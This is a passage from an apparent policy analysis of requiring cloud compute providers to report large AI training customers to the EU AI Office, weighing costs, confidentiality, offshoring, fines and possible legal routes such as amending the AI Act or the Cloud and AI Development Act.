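Developers could object that the reports reveal how much computing power they buy and when, which would interest their rivals and investors. The reports would contain no code, training data or model design, and the AI Office already handles more sensitive documents. Still, a single leak could expose the plans of every large developer. Egan and Heim proposed that US compute providers share information with each other to catch customers who split their orders, but warned that antitrust law might restrict this.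 The EU version would avoid that problem if the AI Office added up each customer's hours, because competing cloud companies wouldn't need to see each other's customer lists.

Cost is a more serious concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expected their scheme to be far cheaper because it would cover only the few customers training models on the scale of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Many more companies can now reach the EU's threshold. Reaching it takes 7.0 million GPU-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 per hour, and the 2 million hours that trigger a report cost $4 million. A company could reach the trigger just by running 230 chips around the clock for a year to serve its chatbot.

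Compute providers could produce most of each report from their billing systems. The AI Office would have more work, because many of the reported customers would never have trained a large model. Its small unit could probably examine only the customers that had booked large connected clusters.

Companies also complain about overlapping rules. Connect Europe (2026), a telecommunications industry group, asked in November for cloud rules that avoid "unnecessary duplication and fragmentation". It was commenting on a different proposal, but the complaint would partly apply here because model providers already hold invoices that the AI Office can request. A second set of records is mostly redundant for a company that has notified a model far above the threshold, so legislators could exempt compute providers from the quarterly reports on such customers. In the other two cases, the second set is valuable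 because the developer did not select the records in it.

A reporting duty could also drive customers abroad. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser rules. The EU has a weaker position in the cloud market than the United States. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three companies from outside the EU control more than 70%. A duty that covered only data centers in the EU would burden companies that the EU wants to help and would miss many of the largest training runs.

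The version described above reduces this problem by covering every company that sells cloud services in the EU, wherever its machines are. A training run moved from Frankfurt to Texas would still be covered if the customer stayed with the same cloud company. But American cloud companies would have to report to the Commission on American customers, some of which might never sell a model in Europe. The US government would probably object. It has already increased its pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that oversight through compute providers can succeed only if several countries adopt it.

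The last problem is that the records show how much capacity a customer rented but not which model it trained, and no change to the design would solve this. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times the compute of the final training run, because of repeated experiments and refinements. A company whose largest model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore use enough chip-hours for 8 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office would then have reason to question a company that had done nothing wrong. Even so, a compute provider's report can justify an inquiry and expose a false answer.

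### Relying on developers and heavier fines

The EU could instead keep the present system and raise the fines. This would need no register of customers, and only companies that broke the rules would pay. Large developers already have strong reasons to be honest. Many employees know about a major training run, and any of them might report it years later. Investors or customers might also punish concealment more severely than the Commission would.

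However, fines deter only companies that expect to be caught. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for not notifying. If it saves €5 million by avoiding the Article 55 duties and sees a 5% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €1.5 million. To make concealment unprofitable, the EU would have to raise the maximum fine above €100 million, or 10% of turnover, or keep it at €30 million and raise the chance of discovery above 17%. A reporting duty might well raise the chance that much for companies that rent their chips.

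The history of bank reporting offers some support to both approaches. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. But compute providers would be in the same position as the banks, so the example also shows that a reporting duty on them would need its own penalties.

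Tax data suggest that self-reporting can be much more accurate when a third party reports the same information. For 2014 to 2016, the US tax authority estimated that individual taxpayers misreported about 6% of income that banks and other third parties also reported in detail, but 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting. The comparison is imperfect because people with unreported income often run small cash businesses, while large AI developers are few and prominent. It fits lesser-known developers better, and public estimates are also most likely to miss those developers.

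### Legal paths

The most direct path would be to amend the AI Act by adding the reporting duty to Chapter V and extending Articles 91 and 101 so that the Commission could question and fine compute providers. The Digital Omnibus on AI took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its adoption in July 2026. Imposing a new duty on cloud companies would probably take longer, since the Omnibus largely postponed or simplified existing duties.

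A smaller amendment could let the AI Office question any company that might hold relevant information, as the Commission already can under the Digital Services Act. This would help in the second case, where the office knows the developer and suspects that a supplier is missing. It would do little in the third, because the office would not know there was anything to ask about.

Legislators could also add the duty to the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 to expand computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission's explanation of the proposed articles mentions no duty to report customers or training runs. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor the computing capacity available in the EU and the demand for data centers, but not individual customers. Article 26 would let national authorities question cloud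 companies and inspect their premises, but only about suspected infringements of that act.

The CADA proposal was still in the legislative process on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* mentions a draft report by the Parliament, so there may still be time for amendments. But the reporting duty would fit awkwardly into this law because national authorities would enforce its cloud rules, whereas the AI Office supervises AI models. The law is also meant to attract investment in data centers, and a new reporting burden would work against that aim.

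A commitment in the code of practice would not require legislation. Signatories could promise to name all their compute providers and authorize them to answer the AI Office's questions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025 as model providers, and all three also rent out chips, so a commitment that included their cloud businesses would cover much of the market. They might refuse to include those businesses, because the code is meant to help model providers show compliance with their own duties. Cloud companies that develop no models have no reason to sign the code, and neither does a developer that wants to stay silent.

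The EU could also make reporting a condition for selling cloud services to public bodies. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies would generally have to use cloud services that authorities have recognized at one of four assurance levels. The European Commission could amend the criteria for these levels without a new law and would have to review them at least every 18 months. In theory, it could add a requirement that providers report their large AI customers. But the criteria concern the EU's independence from foreign suppliers, and a court might find that reports about other customers have too little to do with the service a public body is buying.

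A procurement condition would influence cloud companies that want government contracts, but not those that rent chips only to AI developers. It might also have little effect on the market. Warso and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the planned procurement rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European alternative grow. The proposed act would also have the EU and its member states provide computing time for selected frontier AI projects. They could require reports on how those projects used that time, but they would already know which developers were involved.
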